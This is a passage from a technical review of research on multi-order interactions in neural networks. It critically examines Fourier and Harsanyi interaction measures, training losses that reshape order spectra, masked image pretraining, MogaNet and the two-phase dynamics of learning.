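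SPEX tests this on trained models. Kang and colleagues mask words or sentences and search for a small set of Fourier coefficients that reproduces the model's scores on new masks. They report that the interactions usually have degree below 5. One example is a puzzle that GPT-4o mini nearly always fails, in which a trolley is rolling away from the people on the track. A term of degree 4 pushes the model towards the wrong answer. It combines the two occurrences of "trolley" with "pulling" and "lever", words that also appear together in the familiar version of the problem.

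The search's settings limit it to terms of roughly degree 5 or less, so it is biased towards low degrees. Kang and colleagues also fitted the best possible approximation of each maximum degree to short inputs, without that limit. The gain in accuracy from each extra degree is the share of the score's variance that belongs to that degree. The table gives these shares in per cent for a DistilBERT sentiment classifier and for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answering questions from the HotpotQA dataset. The last row gives the shares expected if the scores were random.

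| Input | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 4 | Higher or unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews of 8–15 words | 84 | 12 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 38 | 25 | 14 | 7 | 16 |
| Random scores, ten variables | 1 | 4 | 12 | 21 | 62 |

In both models, higher degrees account for steadily less of the variance. For the film reviews, no unexplained variance remains that could form a second peak at high degrees. For HotpotQA, 16 per cent is unexplained, which could include some high-degree terms as well as errors in the fit. The evidence is weaker on longer inputs. For reviews of more than 1,000 words, SPEX explains 71 per cent of the variance, compared with 59 per cent for a purely additive model, and the remaining 29 per cent could belong to any degree.

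Deng and colleagues reported a U-shaped spectrum by context order for DistilBERT on a sentiment task, which is consistent with a preference for low degrees. If there were ten variables and the film-review coefficients had random signs, the formula for Δv would make a typical interaction at the middle context order about two-thirds as large as one at the lowest or highest order. With the HotpotQA shares, excluding the unexplained part, it would be about half as large. A preference for low degrees is therefore enough to produce a moderate U by context order, without any separate strength at high degrees.

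Fourier coefficients also describe a model mainly on inputs that are about half visible. With 256 words, almost every random mask leaves between 96 and 160 of them visible. For long inputs, the coefficients therefore reflect little of how the model behaves when almost all the words are masked or almost all are visible, which is where Deng and colleagues found the strongest interactions. The model could behave quite differently there, and the ends of its curve could be higher than this calculation suggests.

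These measurements also don't show that gradient descent causes the bias, because the tasks may have a low degree. Every HotpotQA question in the set can be answered from at most three sentences. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest degree-3 interaction that SPEX found was among the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. A model that had learned this task perfectly might need few terms of higher degree. The parity experiments are better evidence about learning, because the researchers choose the target's degree and can compare results across degrees.

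Butler and colleagues also applied the method inside a model, treating attention heads as the variables. An attention head is a component of a transformer that moves information between positions in the text. They switched off random subsets of 96 heads from three neighbouring layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 5,000 times and recorded the model's accuracy on 120 history questions. They repeated this for early, middle and late layers. Interactions between heads accounted for a larger share of the variance in the later layers, especially interactions within the same layer. They divide this variance into single-head effects, interactions within a layer and interactions across layers, but not by degree, so the published results don't show whether the preference for low degrees extends to a model's internal components, although the data could.

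## Changing which orders a network uses

Deng and colleagues can change a network's order spectrum by adding a term to its training loss. This lets them compare networks with the same architecture and dataset but different spectra, to test whether weak middle orders do any harm. Researchers at Westlake University assume they do, and have designed a pretraining method and a convolutional network to strengthen the middle orders. In all of this work, "order" means context order.

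### Isolating a range of orders

Each added term compares the network's scores on two masked versions of the same image. Let S1 be a random set with a fraction r1 of the patches, and let S2 be a larger random set that includes all of S1 and has a fraction r2. The comparison is

Δu(r1,r2) = the average of v(S2) − (r2/r1)·v(S1) over random choices of S1 and S2.

Suppose the score is 0 on a blank image, averages 3 with 30 per cent of the patches visible, and averages 9 with 70 per cent visible. Then Δu(0.3,0.7) = 9 − (7/3)·3 = 2. If the score had grown in proportion to the number of visible patches, it would have been 7 at 70 per cent, and Δu would be 0.

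On average, the effects of single patches do grow in this proportion, so they cancel and only interactions remain. The decomposition of the output, averaged over all sets S of k variables, gives the weight of each order:

average of v(S) = v(∅) + k·M + Σ_m (k−1−m)·A^(m),

where m runs from 0 to k−2, M is the mean single effect and A^(m) is the mean of I^(m)(i,j) over all pairs. Take this expression for k = r2·n and subtract r2/r1 times the expression for k = r1·n. Apart from a constant that depends on the blank image, Δu is then a weighted sum of the A^(m), with these weights:

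- (r2/r1 − 1)(m+1) for m up to r1·n − 2
- r2·n − 1 − m for m from r1·n − 1 to r2·n − 2
- 0 for larger m.

This is Theorem 2 of the 2021 paper. The weights rise to a peak next to r1·n and fall to zero just below r2·n. If r1 is 0, the ratio r2/r1 is undefined, so Deng and colleagues use v(S2) − v(∅) instead. That version keeps the effects of single patches, and its weights are largest at order 0. With ten variables, the three versions used in their main comparison have these weights:

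| Context order m | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Δu(0, 0.5) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Δu(0.3, 0.7) | 1.3 | 2.7 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Δu(0.7, 1) | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The subtraction does not remove all interactions below r1·n, although Deng and colleagues write in their 2025 paper that it leaves only those that appear as the context grows from r1·n to r2·n. With many variables, the interactions below r1·n carry r1/r2 of the total weight, which is 43 per cent for Δu(0.3,0.7) and 70 per cent for Δu(0.7,1).

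### The two losses

During training, Deng and colleagues compute Δu separately for each class from the network's logits, the raw class scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities. They use one random pair of sets in place of the average, then apply softmax to the Δu values.

The first loss, L+, is the cross-entropy between the resulting probabilities and the true label. Ordinary training applies the same penalty to predictions on complete images. L+ is low when Δu alone is enough to identify the correct class. The second loss, L−, is the negative entropy of the probabilities, which is lowest when Δu is equal for all classes and so contains no information about the label. The total loss is

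classification loss on the complete image + λ1·L+ + λ2·L−,

where λ1 and λ2 set the strength of each term. The main comparison uses one normally trained network and three modified ones:

| Network | Added loss | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Low-order | L−(0.7, 1) | Weaker interactions above 0.7n |
| Middle-order | L+(0.3, 0.7) | Stronger interactions from 0.3n to 0.7n |
| High-order | L−(0, 0.5) | Weaker interactions below 0.5n |

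The added loss has a strength of 1, except in the low-order VGG networks on Tiny-ImageNet, where it is 0.1.

The measured spectra of AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19 usually changed as intended, mainly at orders between r1·n and r2·n. Deng and colleagues report this selectivity as an experimental finding, and Theorem 2 does not explain it. Δu depends on the average scores at only two mask sizes, so many different spectra can produce the same value. Δu also sums signed interactions, whereas J^(m) uses their absolute values.

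The control is nevertheless quite precise. Larger values of λ1 and λ2 produced larger changes, and combining L+(0.2,0.4) with L+(0.6,0.8) produced a spectrum with two peaks. Gradient descent can therefore produce strong middle-order interactions when the loss favours them, so their usual weakness reflects a tendency of ordinary training rather than an inability of these networks to represent them.

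Training with the added losses takes about three times as long, because most steps run the network on two masked images as well as the complete one. On CIFAR-10, 200 epochs of AlexNet took 0.46 hours normally, 1.36 hours with L+ and 1.27 hours with L−. For VGG-16 on Tiny-ImageNet, training time rose from 9 hours to about 27. The only exception was AlexNet on Tiny-ImageNet, which took roughly twice as long as normal.

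### Similar accuracy with different spectra

The four versions classify complete images about equally well, although they differ much more in their loss gaps and adversarial accuracy. These are their accuracies in per cent:

| Dataset and network | Normal | Low-order | Middle-order | High-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 88.52 | 86.97 | 86.65 | 88.68 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 90.50 | 89.99 | 90.29 | 90.84 |
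| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 90.61 | 89.74 | 90.03 | 90.79 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.00 | 58.68 | 53.88 | 56.12 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, VGG-16 | 56.16 | 55.60 | 55.84 | 55.36 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, VGG-19 | 52.56 | 55.04 | 53.36 | 53.28 |

Thirteen of the 18 modified networks have accuracies within one percentage point of the normal network's. The largest differences are on Tiny-ImageNet, where Deng and colleagues used only 50 of the 200 classes. With the usual 50 validation images per class, each of those accuracies has a sampling error of about one point, so most of the differences there could be due to chance.

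There is no sign that stronger middle orders improve accuracy. The middle-order network is less accurate than the normal one in five of the six comparisons, and its accuracy is 0.7 points lower on average across all six. If weak middle orders limited the accuracy of normal networks, the middle-order versions should have done better.

Deng and colleagues conclude that a network does not need low-order and high-order interactions to classify images, because middle-order ones can provide the necessary information. The middle-order network is weak evidence for this, because L+(0.3,0.7) strengthens middle-order interactions without penalising low-order and high-order ones. Those could be as strong as before and only make up a smaller share of the spectrum.

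### Training on masked images

The losses change more than the order spectrum, because they also train the network on masked images. The spectrum is itself a measurement on masked images, so a network can acquire a different spectrum simply by learning a different response to grey patches. Each of the three modified networks learns a particular response:

- **Low-order.** L−(0.7,1) is lowest when the logits on an image with 30 per cent of its patches hidden are 0.7 times the logits on the complete image, up to a constant that is the same for every class. The network then ranks the classes in the same order in both cases, so the loss trains it to tolerate missing patches.
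- **Middle-order.** L+(0.3,0.7) falls when the network favours the correct class with 70 per cent of the patches visible. But it also falls when the network gives that class a low score with 30 per cent visible. A drop of one unit there raises Δu by 2.33, so the loss can encourage wrong answers on heavily masked images.
- **High-order.** L−(0,0.5) is lowest when a half-masked image gets the same class probabilities as a blank one. The network learns to ignore whatever the visible half contains.

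A network could meet the high-order condition perfectly and still make the same predictions on complete images as an ordinary classifier. For example, it could divide images into ten patches, give its normal score if at least eight are visible, and otherwise give the score of a blank image. All its interaction strength would then be at orders 6 and 7. Such a network would explain why a large change in the spectrum can leave accuracy almost unchanged.

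The real networks are probably not this simple, but two controls would show how closely they resemble this case. The first is to measure their spectra with a different baseline, such as blurred patches. If the altered spectrum disappeared, the network would only have learned to react to grey. The second is to train an ordinary network on the same masked images with their correct labels, which would separate the effect of seeing masks from the effect of the losses. The 2021 paper includes neither control.

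### The test of global structure

Deng and colleagues also tested whether high-order networks rely more on the overall structure of an object. They masked images either by hiding random patches across the whole image, which breaks up its structure, or by hiding patches around the border, which keeps the centre whole. For each method, they plotted accuracy against the proportion of patches left visible. They used the area between the two curves to measure how much a network depends on structure.

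For VGG-16 and AlexNet on both image datasets, this area was largest for the high-order networks, which lost far more accuracy under random masking. The middle-order networks fell between the low-order and high-order ones. The low-order networks did about equally well under both kinds of masking on CIFAR-10, and better under random masking on Tiny-ImageNet. Deng and colleagues suggest that scattered patches provide more varied local information than neighbouring patches in the centre. They found a similar contrast between high-order and normal networks when the visible region was in a random position instead of the centre.

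These results are consistent with high-order networks capturing global structure and low-order networks relying on local features, but the training losses alone could also produce them. The high-order network has learned to treat a randomly half-masked image as blank, so it should do badly on such images even if it has learned nothing about structure. The low-order network has learned to keep its predictions when random patches are missing. Only one of the two kinds of masking in the test was therefore also used in training.

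Random masking also creates more artificial edges in the image. If half the patches in a 16 × 16 grid are visible, a random mask creates about 240 borders between visible and grey patches, but a compact central region has only about 46. A network sensitive to these edges would therefore do worse under random masking even if it did not use the object's shape.

Shuffling the patches of a complete image would be a better test, because it destroys the structure without hiding any content. If high-order networks rely more on structure, they should lose more accuracy than normal ones in this test. Shuffling would also create borders between mismatched patches, but no network would have seen these in training.

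### Pretraining on masked images

In masked image modelling, a network first learns to reconstruct hidden parts of unlabelled images and then trains on labelled ones. Existing methods often hide 60 or 70 per cent of the image, so the network has to predict the hidden part from a moderate amount of context. Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Architecture-Agnostic Masked Image Modeling* that this teaches the network middle-order interactions, and they designed their method, A²MIM, to strengthen the effect.

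A²MIM hides 60 per cent of each image in blocks of 32 × 32 pixels and differs from earlier methods in three ways:

1. It fills the hidden blocks with the average colour. The closest earlier method, SimMIM, uses a learned placeholder.
2. It adds the learned placeholder to the network's internal features, by default at the third stage of a convolutional network.
3. It adds a loss that compares the Fourier transforms of the original and reconstructed images, with more weight on frequencies that the network reconstructs badly.

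The third change depends on an analogy between medium spatial frequencies and middle orders. Spatial frequency describes how finely an image varies from place to place. Li and colleagues do not derive a link between spatial frequency and context order, so we can only find out whether the Fourier loss affects the order spectrum by measuring the spectrum.

They measured J^(m) on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, using patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Pretrained networks had stronger interactions than networks trained only on labels at orders between 0.05n and 0.5n for ViT-S, a small vision transformer, and between 0.1n and 0.55n for ResNet-50. The ViT-S range includes orders below 0.1n, where Deng and colleagues already find strong interactions in ordinary networks. On the full ImageNet, A²MIM had stronger interactions than SimMIM between 0.2n and 0.6n.

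Accuracy also improved. ViT-B, a larger transformer, reached 84.2 per cent on ImageNet with A²MIM, compared with 83.8 with SimMIM and 81.8 without pretraining. For ResNet-50, the figures were 80.4, 79.9 and 79.8. To find out where the gain came from, Li and colleagues added the components one at a time and measured accuracy on ImageNet-100:

| Training method | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| SimMIM | 87.75 | 85.10 |
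| With average-colour filling | 88.19 | 85.27 |
| Plus Fourier loss without frequency weights | 88.47 | 86.05 |
| Plus frequency weights | 88.73 | 86.41 |
| Plus placeholder at the best layer | 88.86 | 86.62 |

The main comparison of components reports only accuracy. It does not include the order spectrum at each step, so readers cannot tell whether the components that improve accuracy are the ones that strengthen the middle orders.

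The first component, average-colour filling, is the most likely to affect the measurement directly. Networks pretrained with A²MIM have seen many images with average-colour patches, and measuring interaction order involves hiding patches in much the same way. A stronger response to half-visible images could therefore come from familiarity with the mask. For ViT-S, however, the filling adds only 0.17 points of accuracy, while the weighted Fourier loss adds 1.14. If the filling caused most of the change in the spectrum, that change would have little to do with the gain in accuracy.

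Familiarity with masks may still be useful, whatever its relation to interaction order, because objects in real scenes often block one another. Li and colleagues found that masked pretraining made both kinds of network more accurate on partly hidden images. Training methods that erase or replace parts of labelled images also helped, but less.

### Several ranges of convolution in one network

*MogaNet*, from the same laboratory, tries to strengthen the middle orders through the architecture. Its main block passes the features through a 5 × 5 convolution and then divides the channels (the separate feature maps) into three groups in the ratio 1:3:4. The first group continues unchanged. The second goes through another 5 × 5 convolution, whose inputs are spaced apart so that it spans 9 × 9 positions. The third goes through a 7 × 7 convolution with wider spacing, which spans 19 × 19. A gate computed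 from the same input then scales each combined feature up or down.

The design treats the three groups as sources of low-order, middle-order and high-order features. But a wider convolution relates positions that are farther apart, and distance need not correspond to context order. One of the paper's own measurements suggests that it doesn't, since SLaK, a network with convolutions up to 51 × 51, still has weak middle orders.

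A second block adjusts the channels. At each position, it summarises all the channels in one value and uses each channel's difference from that value to bring out information the network would otherwise neglect.

MogaNet-S, the version with 25 million parameters, reaches 83.4 per cent accuracy on ImageNet. ConvNeXt-T, a standard convolutional network with 29 million parameters, reaches 82.1 per cent, and Swin-T, a transformer with 28 million, reaches 81.3 per cent. In object detection on the COCO dataset, using the same detection system, MogaNet-S has an average precision of 46.7 and ConvNeXt-T 44.2.

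The evidence here is better than for A²MIM because *MogaNet* reports both accuracy and order spectra for partial versions of the network. The baseline's spectrum has a deep dip at the middle orders. Adding the gated block makes the dip shallower, and the channel adjustment makes it shallower still. Accuracy also rises as the middle orders strengthen, from 82.2 per cent for the baseline to 82.9 for the full network without the channel adjustment and 83.4 for the full network.

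The additions also raise the number of parameters from 23 million to 24 million and then 25 million, and the gate gives the network a new way to suppress irrelevant features. The channel adjustment strengthens the middle orders too, even though it works on one position at a time and so doesn't combine patches itself. The change in the spectrum may therefore be a side effect of a better network.

MogaNet's multi-order convolutions explain only a small part of its gain in accuracy. Removing them from MogaNet-S lowers accuracy by 0.3 points, whereas removing the whole gated module lowers it by 0.7. In a separate experiment, changes to a smaller version raised accuracy from 76.6 to 79.0 per cent. The gate and the channel adjustment each added 0.7 points, and replacing a single 7 × 7 convolution with the three parallel groups added 0.5.

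Changing the interaction orders a network uses while keeping its architecture fixed would test the value of middle orders more fairly. The middle-order networks of Deng and colleagues come closest to this test, and they were slightly less accurate than normal networks. *MogaNet* nonetheless cites that work while describing middle-order interactions as empirically more useful for classification. The result does not rule out a benefit, because the loss used to train those networks can reward mistakes on heavily masked images and could have harmed their accuracy. Researchers could apply L−(0.3,0.7) to MogaNet to suppress its middle orders. If those interactions weakened and accuracy fell to the baseline's level, the case that middle orders improve accuracy would be much stronger.

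### Graph networks

In a graph neural network, the variables are nodes, such as the atoms of a molecule, and each layer passes information only along the edges between them. *Discovering the Representation Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks* (2022) applies a reformulated but equivalent version of the multi-order interaction to these networks. It traces the weakness of particular orders to how researchers construct the graph, and proposes changing the edges, known as rewiring, to remedy it.

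A graph can restrict interactions more severely than ordinary training does in an image network. In a three-layer graph network that sums one output from each node, each output depends only on nodes within three steps, so two nodes seven or more steps apart never influence the same output. Their interaction is therefore exactly zero in every context, regardless of training. Adding an edge that brings the two nodes within six steps of each other makes an interaction possible.

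Rewiring is therefore a clear way to change which nodes interact, but it also changes how far and how easily all information travels through the graph. Either change could improve accuracy. To attribute an improvement to interaction order, researchers would have to compare the method with a control that adds the same number of edges, over similar distances, without regard to order.

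## How the mix of orders changes during training

In this section, "order" on its own means subset order, the number of variables in a Harsanyi dividend. Deng and colleagues found that a network's U-shaped spectrum by context order appears by about the tenth epoch and then remains stable. Other papers from the same group report that the distribution by subset order keeps changing. Before training, most interaction strength is at middle orders. Training first removes the middle-order and high-order interactions, then adds interactions of gradually higher order.

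### Two phases of learning

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning*, reported the same two-phase change in every network they tested. Before training, interactions are strongest at middle orders and weak at the lowest and highest orders, a distribution they compare to a spindle. In the first phase, middle-order interactions weaken and low-order ones strengthen, until almost only low-order interactions remain. In the second phase, the network learns interactions of increasingly high order. Test accuracy still improves during this phase because the network learns useful features along with overfitted ones.

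| Input | Networks | Datasets | The ten variables | Value when hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | LeNet, AlexNet, VGG-11, VGG-13, VGG-16 | MNIST, CIFAR-10, CUB-200-2011 (birds), Tiny-ImageNet | Patches of an early feature map | Zero |
| Text | BERT-Tiny, BERT-Medium | SST-2 | Words | The model's mask token |
| Point clouds | DGCNN | ShapeNet | Clusters of points | The cluster's average position |

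In *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found the same two phases in a similar set of networks and proposed a theory to explain them. They trained most networks for 256 epochs and the point-cloud network for 512, and measured interactions on 50 test inputs per network.

### How the strength at each order is computed

With ten variables there are only 1,024 masked inputs, so no sampling of contexts is necessary. The score is the log odds of the correct class, which both papers split into an AND part and an OR part, as Zhou and colleagues did for Go. Ren and colleagues then keep only the salient interactions, those at least 3 per cent as large as the average of |v(N) − v(∅)|. The strength at order k is

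the sum of |I(S)| over all salient AND and OR interactions with |S| = k,

averaged over inputs and divided by the mean strength over all orders.

As with J^(m), this division makes the curves relative, so they cannot show whether the first phase removes the initial interactions. Suppose the middle orders have a total strength of 1 throughout, while the low orders grow from almost nothing to 50. The middle orders' share then falls from nearly all of the total to 2 per cent, although no interaction has disappeared. The threshold also rises as the network's scores spread out during training, so an interaction of constant size can drop below it. Curves of absolute strength with a fixed threshold would show whether the initial interactions are removed.

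The choice of variables also restricts the two-phase results to the high end of the full range of context orders. For most image datasets, the researchers divide the feature map into 64 patches and use ten, picked at random from the central 36, as variables. They mask only those ten, so the other 54 stay visible in every input, and v(∅) is the score of an image with just ten patches masked. If all 64 patches counted as variables, the dividend of a pair would be its pair effect at context order 54, or about 0.84n.

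### When the second phase begins

The second phase appears to begin at about the time the loss gap starts to grow, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence that the phases explain how overfitting starts. But part of this agreement follows from their method, because they use the epoch at which the gap begins to widen as the boundary between the phases. They did observe that most networks had almost only low-order interactions just before that epoch. A stricter test would locate the turning point from the interactions alone and then compare it with the loss curves.

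Ren and colleagues also deliberately strengthened the overfitting in some of the networks by giving random labels to 1 per cent of the training images in MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 5 per cent in CUB-200-2011. A network can fit such labels only by memorising them, so the random labels probably make the second phase more pronounced. They cannot be its only cause, because the networks trained on Tiny-ImageNet, SST-2 and ShapeNet went through the same two phases without added label noise.

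### How much of the spindle is a count of subsets

The initial spindle may come mostly from the number of subsets at each order and have little to do with neural networks. The strength at an order is a sum over all subsets of that size, and ten variables have 252 subsets of five but only ten of one. Zhang and colleagues prove the spindle by assuming that all dividends of an untrained network are random numbers with the same spread, which makes the expected strength at order k proportional to C(n,k), the number of subsets of size k.

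That assumption conflicts with the later theory from the same group. If the scores on different masked inputs are independent random numbers, a dividend of k variables is typically 2^(k/2) times as large as the error in one score, as the group's work on sparse interactions had already noted. The summed strength is then proportional to C(n,k)·2^(k/2), and its peak moves from order 5 to order 6:

| Order | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
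|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of subsets | 10 | 45 | 120 | 210 | 252 | 210 | 120 | 45 | 10 | 1 |
| Share of strength if all dividends have the same spread (%) | 1.0 | 4.4 | 11.7 | 20.5 | 24.6 | 20.5 | 11.7 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Share of strength if the scores are independent (%) | 0.2 | 1.3 | 5.0 | 12.5 | 21.2 | 25.0 | 20.2 | 10.7 | 3.4 | 0.5 |

With independent scores, the summed strength rises by a factor of about 100 from order 1 to order 5, because there are 25 times as many subsets and the typical dividend is 4 times as large. From order 6 to order 10, the sum falls even though the typical dividend again becomes 4 times as large, so the right-hand side of the spindle is due entirely to the falling number of subsets.

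Dividing each sum by C(n,k) would give the average strength per subset, which has no peak in the middle in either case. It is flat if all dividends have the same spread, and rises steadily if the scores are independent. An untrained network would show a real preference for middle orders only if the peak survived this division. (The thresholds and the fitted split between AND and OR would change the exact shares.)

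The dominance of low orders after the first phase reflects large individual effects, because there are fewer interactions at low orders than at middle orders. If orders 1 and 5 have the same summed strength, the average single-variable effect must be 25 times as large as the average five-variable dividend.

### Learning as regression with noise

The theory of Ren and colleagues treats each dividend as a weight that the network must learn. For one input, let w*_T be the dividend of the set T in the fully trained network. The trained network's score on a masked input is the sum of w*_T over all visible subsets T. The theory assumes that learning amounts to finding weights w_T that reproduce these scores on all 2^n masked inputs.

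With exact information, the best solution is w_T = w*_T. To describe earlier stages of training, Ren and colleagues assume that the network's parameters are noisy and that the noise gradually diminishes. Each weight has a trigger, which is 1 when all of T is visible and 0 otherwise, and the noise adds a random error to it. The errors are independent, with variance 2^|T|·σ², where σ² is the noise level. After averaging over the noise, the quantity to minimise is

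average over S of (y_S − Σ_(T⊆S) w_T)² + σ² · Σ_T 2^|T| · w_T²,

where y_S is the trained network's score when S is visible. The second term is a penalty that doubles with each additional variable. When σ² is large, large sets are too expensive and the solution uses mostly small ones. As σ² falls, larger sets become affordable, and at σ² = 0 the solution is exactly w*.

In the smallest example, the trained network computes the AND of two variables, so its only non-zero dividend is 1 for the pair. The formula gives these intermediate weights:

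| σ² | Each single variable | The pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

Single-variable effects appear first, although the final function has none. They approximate the pairwise interaction until the penalty on that interaction is small enough for it to appear. Under the theory, low-order interactions can therefore be either temporary approximations of higher-order ones or simple patterns that the network keeps.

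The paper states that, in the general case, a low-order set responds more strongly to the target weights than a high-order set does, and that this advantage shrinks as σ² decreases. The evidence is numerical calculations for several values of n, not a general proof.

### Where the rising order comes from

The penalty on large sets depends on how the paper sets up the noise. The paper first shows that independent noise in the scores gives the dividend of T an error with variance 2^|T|·σ². It then divides this error by w_T to express it as noise in the trigger. But its final assumption drops the division and gives the trigger noise a variance of 2^|T|·σ² regardless of the weight. If the division were kept, the weight would cancel when multiplied by the trigger, so the noise would add the same amount to the loss whatever the weights were and would not favour small sets.

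The theory also fits scores on all masked inputs equally, whereas ordinary training mostly uses complete inputs. If the regression used only the complete input, the best weights would be proportional to 2^(−|T|) at every noise level. A pair would always have half the weight of a single variable, and the mix of orders would never change. The predicted rise in order therefore requires the network to learn, in effect, how to respond to partial inputs. Training on many different examples might teach it this, since a pattern often occurs without the rest of a particular image, but the theory does not derive this result.

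Ren and colleagues say that their account of learning is simplified, and they judge it by how well its predictions fit. The argument is best read as a model of a preference for small sets, where σ² determines how strong the preference is.

### How well the predicted curves match

To compare the theory with real networks, Ren and colleagues took the salient interactions of the fully trained network as w*. They computed the predicted distribution over orders for different values of σ² and, for each epoch, chose the value whose prediction best matched the measured distribution. Decreasing values of σ² closely reproduced the second phase in networks trained on images, text and point clouds.

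This is a meaningful test, because a single number per epoch has to fit the strengths at ten orders, and the best values have to fall over time. But the theory works backwards from the final distribution, so it cannot predict how far the order will rise or whether a network will overfit. The paper shows the match as curves, without an error measure, and does not compare it with a simpler rule that also has one adjustable number per epoch, such as multiplying the final strength at order k by q^k and letting q rise towards 1. If that rule fitted equally well, the match would support the idea that high orders emerge gradually, but not the noise model in particular.

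The paper acknowledges that the relation between σ² and training time is unclear. It also makes no numerical predictions for the first phase, in which, by its description, the solution for large σ² replaces the random initial interactions. The theory predicts the interactions at the end of that phase but not how they change during it.

### A second spindle late in training

*Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, a follow-up by Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), suggests that the second phase may not add orders one after another. They took the distribution of interaction strength across orders later in training and subtracted the distribution at the end of the first phase. At the end of the first phase, strength decreased steadily with order. The later change was again spindle-shaped, with most of it at middle orders. The experiments used AlexNet and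 VGG networks on three image datasets and BERT-Medium on SST-2.

A growing spindle would raise the average order even if all the orders in it grew in proportion. To distinguish this from a gradual progression from lower to higher orders, researchers would have to check whether order 4, for example, reaches a fixed fraction of its final strength before order 6 does.

Cheng and colleagues take the absolute value of the change in strength at each order, so a loss counts as newly learned strength. They also normalise the distributions, so growth at middle orders can lower the relative strength of the others. The curve of changes may therefore combine interactions that the network gained with losses of relative strength.

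Cheng and colleagues also offer an explanation for the second spindle. Late in training, the network learns to fit a few hard examples, and the resulting changes act like random noise on most other inputs. Random changes, like random starting weights, produce a spindle because there are more subsets of middle size. On this account, much of the rise in order would be a side effect of memorising particular examples and would not require the network to build increasingly complex patterns for typical inputs.

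### Interactions from layer to layer

The same dividends can also be tracked through the layers of a trained network. In *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024) froze the network and trained a linear classifier on each layer's features for the network's original task. They then used the classifier's log odds as the score for computing that layer's interactions.

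They compared each interaction with the same one in the final layer. If both have the same sign, the smaller size is the shared part. Suppose an interaction is 0.5 in a middle layer and 0.3 in the final layer. Then 0.3 is shared, and later layers discard the remaining 0.2. If the signs differ, nothing is shared. For each order, two ratios summarise the result:

- completeness is the shared strength divided by the strength in the final layer
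- redundancy is the discarded strength divided by the strength in the current layer.

The networks included a seven-layer perceptron, VGG-11 and ResNet-20 for images, and BERT and DistilBERT for text. In most of them, early and middle layers already contained most of the final interactions, along with many that later layers discarded, so redundancy first rose and then fell. Early layers had fewer high-order interactions than later ones. Even the later layers did not reach high completeness for high orders, and the highest four orders contained almost no interactions throughout. In ResNet-20, the later layers mostly discarded high-order interactions without adding new ones. A perceptron trained on tabular data was an exception because it acquired the final interactions quickly without many redundant ones.

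Later layers remove high-order interactions much as the first phase of training does, but this happens within a single pass through a trained network. The layer results don't show that the removed interactions are left over from the random starting weights, though tracking the layers at several epochs could test this.

A linear classifier can also miss information that a layer represents in a form it cannot detect, so an interaction that seems to emerge in a later layer may have been present earlier. Some of the apparent turnover may also come from the fitted split between AND and OR, which can change considerably from one fit to the next. However, Cheng and colleagues report that neighbouring layers have similar interactions, which is evidence against a purely random result. Repeating the fit on one layer would show how much turnover appears even when the features do not change.

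### Why both spectra can be right

The two-phase results and the U-shaped spectrum, whose weak middle and strong ends persist through training, can describe the same scores, although they seem to contradict each other. For example, when the random set function has ten variables and independent scores, its average pair interactions form a deep U by context order, while its summed dividends form a spindle that peaks at order 6.

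The large number of combinations at middle orders lowers J^(m) there but raises the summed strength, because the two measures take absolute values at different stages. J^(m) takes them after averaging over contexts, and this averaging cancels the most at middle orders. The summed strength takes the absolute value of every dividend before adding them, so nothing cancels and the orders with many subsets gain the most.

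The same comparison works for smoother functions. Suppose the correlation between two scores is r^d when their masks differ in d variables. Each variable added to a set then multiplies the variance of its dividend by 2(1−r). For r = 0, this is the case of independent scores. For r = 0.5, all dividends have the same spread, as in Zhang and colleagues' proof. These are the results for ten variables:

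| r | Order with the most summed strength | Orders 1–3 (%) | Orders 4–6 (%) | Orders 7–10 (%) | Strength at middle context order, relative to the ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 7 | 59 | 35 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 17 | 66 | 17 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 62 | 37 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 0.98 | 1 | 92 | 8 | 0 | 0.96 |

The peak in subset order moves from 6 to 1 as the function becomes smoother, while the curve over context order stays U-shaped in every row. At a correlation of r = 0.98, this curve is almost flat with ten variables but has a deep dip with 256 patches.

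A function that started at r = 0.5, rose to 0.98 and then fell to 0.9 would therefore go through both phases and keep its U shape. The phases would then reflect how smoothly the score responds to masking. Unlike a random function, trained networks also have interactions that recur across inputs, so the model shows only that the two findings are compatible.

The group's theory of sparse interactions also links context order to subset order. In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) keep the earlier theorem's condition that the average score rises as more variables become visible. They add that the average score's second difference must be at most C/n, where C is a constant. This second difference is the signed average of I^(m)(i,j) over pairs, so a condition on context order limits how many dividends can be large.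 However, the limit depends on how far positive and negative dividends cancel, and it does not determine which subset orders remain.

In the two-phase results, high subset orders are nearly absent at the end of the first phase. This counts against reading the right-hand end of the U as a sign that networks easily learn conjunctions of nearly all the variables, because high subset orders should then be strong early in training. Low-order dividends alone can make the right-hand end high, since they count in full there.

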